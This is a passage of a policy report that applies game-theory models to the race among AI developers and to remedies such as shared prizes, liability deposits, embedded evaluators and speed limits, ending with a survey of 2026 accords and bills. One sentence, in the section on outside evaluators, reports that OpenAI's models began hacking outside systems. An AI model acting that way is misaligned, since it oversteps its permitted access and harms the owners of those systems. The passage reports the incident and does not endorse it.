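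In Gan's model, the effect of one company's restraint depends on how many companies are racing. When there are two, each devotes 11% of its computing power to capability, and the chance of disaster is 53%. If one cut its share to 0.06%, we calculate that the other would cut its own to about 1.4%, because its lead would already make it very likely to win the prize. The chance of disaster would fall to about 15%, roughly four fifths of the reduction a common rule would achieve. With three companies, one company's restraint would achieve only about a quarter of the common rule's reduction, because the other two would still be racing each other.

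Even with only two companies, the one that held back would lose about a tenth of its expected payoff. In Roussel and colleagues' study, the developer that was behind kept racing at levels of danger at which the leader paused.

The leading American AI companies are also so close together that one in second or third place can still hope to win. The leader could safely slow down only if several rivals gave up that hope at about the same time and the leader could tell that they had.

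## Which measures reduce the incentive to race?

A measure that applies to every developer can achieve more than restraint by a single developer. It can change any of four quantities in the models: the prize for coming first, how much a disaster hurts the developer that causes it, how soon rivals notice each other's progress, and the speed of development. Theorists' boldest proposals concern the first two. Companies and governments have so far agreed mostly to measures concerning what outsiders can see.

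### Sharing the prize

In the earlier example of a race to deploy AGI, AGI was worth 100, deployment cost 10 and had a 50% chance of being safe, and each state lost 300 in a disaster. If the follower gets nothing, a state prefers leading to following once AGI is worth more than 20. Tan works out what share the follower would need for that threshold to rise to 620, the value at which deployment starts to benefit the two states taken together. With q for the chance of safe deployment, D for the loss and I for the cost of deploying, the share is

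(1 − q) × D ÷ (I + 2 × (1 − q) × D).

In the example, this is 150 ÷ 310, or about 48%. We can check the answer by supposing AGI is worth 620. The leader then expects 160 from its share, which exactly covers its expected loss of 150 and the cost of 10. The follower expects 150, which covers its expected loss. Leading and following are therefore both worth zero, and if AGI were worth any less, a state would rather follow than lead.

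Tan recommends adjusting the share to the severity of the risk. We calculate that the adjustment would be small for any serious disaster. The share is 37.5% if each state would lose 30, 48% if it would lose 300 and 49% if it would lose 600, and it never exceeds half. Negotiators could therefore agree on a share even if they disagreed about how bad a disaster would be.

The effect of sharing the prize depends on who receives the share. Giving 40% of the prize to the rival raises the preemption threshold to 100, but we calculate that giving the same 40% to the public would raise it only to 33, because following would be no more attractive than before.

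An equal split would go further and turn the contest into a war of attrition. Even if AGI were certain to be safe, the state that deployed it would lose 10 of its 50 by doing so, while the other would keep all 50, so each would wait for the other to deploy. Tan considers it safer to share too much than too little, because he thinks the losses from delay are finite and recoverable.

Tan proposes a windfall clause, an agreement made in advance to share the profits of AGI. But he also assumes that nobody could retaliate against a state whose AGI had worked, so the agreement would be hard to enforce between states.

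One solution is for the leader to share some of its discoveries before the race is over. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states whose research advances at unpredictable times. The first state to develop transformative AI gains a large advantage, but some discoveries turn out to harm both states when either one first uses them. In the proposed bargain, the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Without a rival close behind, the leader has more time to think before it deploys anything risky.

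A leader can persuade a laggard to stop racing by sharing knowledge, even when payments would fail. For example, a laggard might be two years behind and still able to win from up to two and a half years behind. If it accepts annual payments to stop its research while the leader continues, after one year it will be three years behind and unable to win. The leader will then have no reason to keep paying, so a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing. If the leader instead shares enough knowledge to keep the gap at two years, the laggard can always threaten to resume racing, so both have a reason to keep the agreement.

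Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for being ahead are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is far behind can't force the leader to make a deal, while one that is almost level presumably has too good a chance of winning to accept a deal. The deal doesn't require either side to monitor the other perfectly.

Offering civilian help in return for restraint is the only way of sharing the prize that has much of a record. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only 9 have done so. Stafford and Trager think civilian assistance was an important reason countries such as Egypt and Ukraine held back, though they acknowledge that protection by nuclear-armed allies also contributed to the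 treaty's success. Critics worry that the assistance helped spread weapons technology. The risk seems greater with AI, because a method that makes a model better at medicine may also make it better at designing its successor.

### Making the developer pay

Tan's other remedy is a liability that falls only on whoever deploys first. He calculates that a liability of twice each state's loss in a disaster, or 600 in the example, would also raise the preemption threshold to 620. He concedes that nobody could afford to put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe.

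A much smaller liability would be enough in this example. The shared loss cancels out, so the liability has to outweigh only the advantage of leading over following, which is 40. If the chance of having to pay is 50%, we calculate that a liability just above 80 would outweigh it, whether a disaster would cost each state 300 or 3,000. The liability would have to reach 600 only if AGI became worth 620. A regulator could therefore start from an estimate of the prize, which is uncertain but finite.

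Nobody would be left to collect payment after the worst disasters, so Tan proposes that developers set the money aside before deploying. A developer would place it in an escrow account with an independent custodian, or in a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose their money if a specified event occurs. That event would be deployment without an independent safety certificate, and the developer would forfeit the money whether or not harm followed.

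Under Tan's own formula, the developer pays only if its AGI turns out to be unsafe. If an uncertified developer instead always forfeits the money, it needs to put up only half as much. By our calculation, the 600 becomes 300 and the 80 becomes 40.

Such a deposit could deter even an extinction-level gamble, because it doesn't depend on a court surviving. But it deters only developers who lack a certificate. If the certificate is wrong, the deposit provides no protection, and nobody yet has a test that reliably distinguishes safe AGI from unsafe AGI. Tan also admits that a developer might consider the forfeited money a reasonable price for dominating everyone else. Two states would also have difficulty finding a custodian that neither could overrule. The scheme looks more practical for companies, because their governments can seize a deposit.

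Ordinary liability, which a company pays after the harm, is useful mainly for disasters that the company survives. In the example used to introduce Fudenberg and Koh's stopping rule, a company's future profits were worth 1,000. If a disaster would cost it 250 of that, it kept developing until the chance of disaster reached 8% a month. A liability of 750 would bring the limit back to 2%, the same as if the disaster ended all its profits. The company couldn't pay more, because it would have only 750 left. Liability can thus make a survivable disaster as bad for a company as its own end, but no worse unless someone else guarantees the payment.

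Large deposits would also favor large companies. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A company of that size might be able to guarantee hundreds of billions of dollars, but a new competitor could not.

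### Letting others see inside

The threat of renewed racing can hold companies to a slower pace only if each soon notices when another speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, at a hazard of 0.6, a company has to notice within 0.09 periods, or about a month if a period is one year. A rival that could hide its best model for six months would be tempted to cheat. A report every two weeks from someone inside the rival would remove the temptation.

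In his September essay, Amodei called for companies to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. In November, he wrote that Anthropic had begun working with them. Their effect on a race depends on whom they report to. An evaluator who reports only to the company's board may make the company safer, but its rivals learn nothing and have no more reason to hold back. To support pacing, evaluators would need to tell rivals, or a regulator that rivals trusted, whether the company was keeping to the agreed speed. They could do this without revealing how the company's models work.

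Someone also has to act on what the evaluators find. Basu recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had disregarded internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An evaluator whom the company can ignore might have no more effect than those warnings did.

Better observation also has risks. When rivals distrust each other enough, getting information faster can lead each to wait for proof instead of joining a collective halt. Better observation could also trigger the last-minute rush to deploy that Tan fears, so he recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

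The earlier example shows how the combination would work. Suppose the rival is about to deploy a system with a 50% chance of being safe, and the laggard could deploy first, but with only a 40% chance of safety. If the loser gets nothing, rushing and waiting are both worth −150 to the laggard. If the loser gets a fifth of the prize, we calculate that waiting is worth −140 and rushing −158. A share far below 48% would therefore be enough to prevent this sprint. Monitoring would also support Tan's liability scheme, since developers can lose their deposits for uncertified deployments only if those deployments are detected.

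### Limiting speed directly

In Gan's scenario, a common speed limit reduced the chance of disaster much more than one company's restraint did. In the pacing example, both companies preferred racing to pacing when the effective hazard was below 0.5, so no voluntary agreement would slow them down, but a limit imposed by law could.

The authority needs a penalty that outweighs the gain from breaking the limit. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with a 10% chance of disaster, a developer gained 3.5 by racing against a rival that had stopped, and 4.5 by racing against one that raced. A fine between those two figures would turn the game into a coordination problem, and a fine above 4.5 would make stopping the better choice whatever the rival did. Limits on speed also depend on observation, because an authority that caught only half of all violations would need a fine of more than 9 to have the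 same effect.

Licensing can apply at different stages, and the stage that matters most differs between the models. In Tan's race, the danger comes from deployment, so requiring a license to deploy would address it directly. In Fudenberg and Koh's stopping model, the danger comes from advancing the frontier, and a company that needed a license only to sell its technology could keep advancing the frontier in private.

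Amodei's November essay proposes addressing private progress with a speed limit on "full recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds ever better versions of itself. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. If such a rule slowed all three companies in Gan's scenario by that much, we calculate that the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to about 66%. This is only a rough figure because it combines two models with different assumptions. The wait therefore seems worthwhile, but it would leave most of the danger in place.

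Slowing down would also delay AI's benefits, a loss that the models mostly leave out. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. People who would die during a delay would find it hard to accept Tan's view that the losses from it are recoverable. They might still prefer a delay if it greatly reduced their chance of dying in a disaster, but a limit that did little to reduce that risk would be hard to justify to them.

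### What exists in December 2026

None of these measures has yet been shown to reduce an AI race in practice. Anthropic's embedded evaluators and its 14-day wait are too new to judge. Most other measures are voluntary statements or proposals.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies signed in September; not legally binding | Observation |
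| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Six countries and ten companies signed in November; no deadlines | Observation |
| Amodei's legislative principles | Proposal; Anthropic has taken first steps voluntarily | Observation, speed |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in Congress; not law | Observation, and speed if the regulator blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed in Congress; not law | Observation, speed of release |
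| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress; not law | Private cost of harm, observation, speed |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on September 29. Basu describes it as a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules.

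A company that broke the accord would risk embarrassment but no penalty. The accord might still help in a coordination problem, where each company wants to be careful if the others are and mainly needs reassurance that they will be. It would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei signed it and called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord refers vaguely to future laws, but Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president stressed that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

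The Paris Call, signed on November 9, is an even weaker restraint on racing. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

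Amodei's outline for legislation has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The first three would mainly improve observation, and the last two would limit speed. If Congress adopted them, they would have more force than either declaration, because he also wants the government to be able to block risky training.

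Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compares the three main proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend largely on how the regulator used its powers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. That requirement alone would not stop the company from using the model internally.

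The SAFE AI Act would change the most. It would place government evaluators inside companies, let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. Since a developer would pay after the harm, liability would work best for disasters the developer could survive. Most of the act's measures would start after 18 months, as long as the entire race in Gan's scenario.

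None of the six measures would split the prize among developers. That is a serious gap if Tan's model describes the race, because he expects developers to fear coming second even with liability and monitoring in place. The gap matters less if AI companies can still make money when they come second, as they have so far.

The White House has taken a small step by moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote. A hotline can't stop a country determined to cheat, but it could keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for the start of a rush to get ahead.

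### Cartels and outsiders

A joint slowdown by companies can look like a cartel. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a hazard of 0.9, pacing was worth 16% more to each company than racing. The companies gain because they are more likely to avoid disaster, but customers still wait longer for better products. A court would struggle to distinguish the slowdown from ordinary collusion by profits alone.

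On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust*, published by the US Chamber of Commerce in November, most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

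The companies also face the opposite complaint. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reports that nonprofits sued them and Meta in November to block further development of the most advanced models. A legal limit on the speed of development would remove much of the antitrust problem, because the companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other to slow down.

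A law could still protect the companies that are already ahead. Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg*, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has attracted this accusation before. The concern is reasonable because audits and licenses cost a small company proportionally more, and a rule that froze everyone's position would benefit whoever was in front. The models of competition described earlier give conflicting results on whether having fewer competitors would at least make the race safer. Rules that applied only above a high level of capability would spare most newcomers, though not those trying to catch up with the leaders.

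Rivals outside the agreement limit what any of these measures can achieve. Suppose American companies are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones and a law halves their speed. If the Chinese companies keep their present pace, they will catch up in one to two years. If export controls on chips slowed them to three quarters of that pace, catching up would take two to four years. Amodei wants to combine slower development with strict export controls.

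Export controls could make a bargain with China harder to reach. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader makes a deal only if the laggard is close enough to be a threat, and the leader keeps the deal by sharing technology. Withholding technology and widening the gap give the United States more time to negotiate but less reason to offer anything, and they give China less reason to accept.
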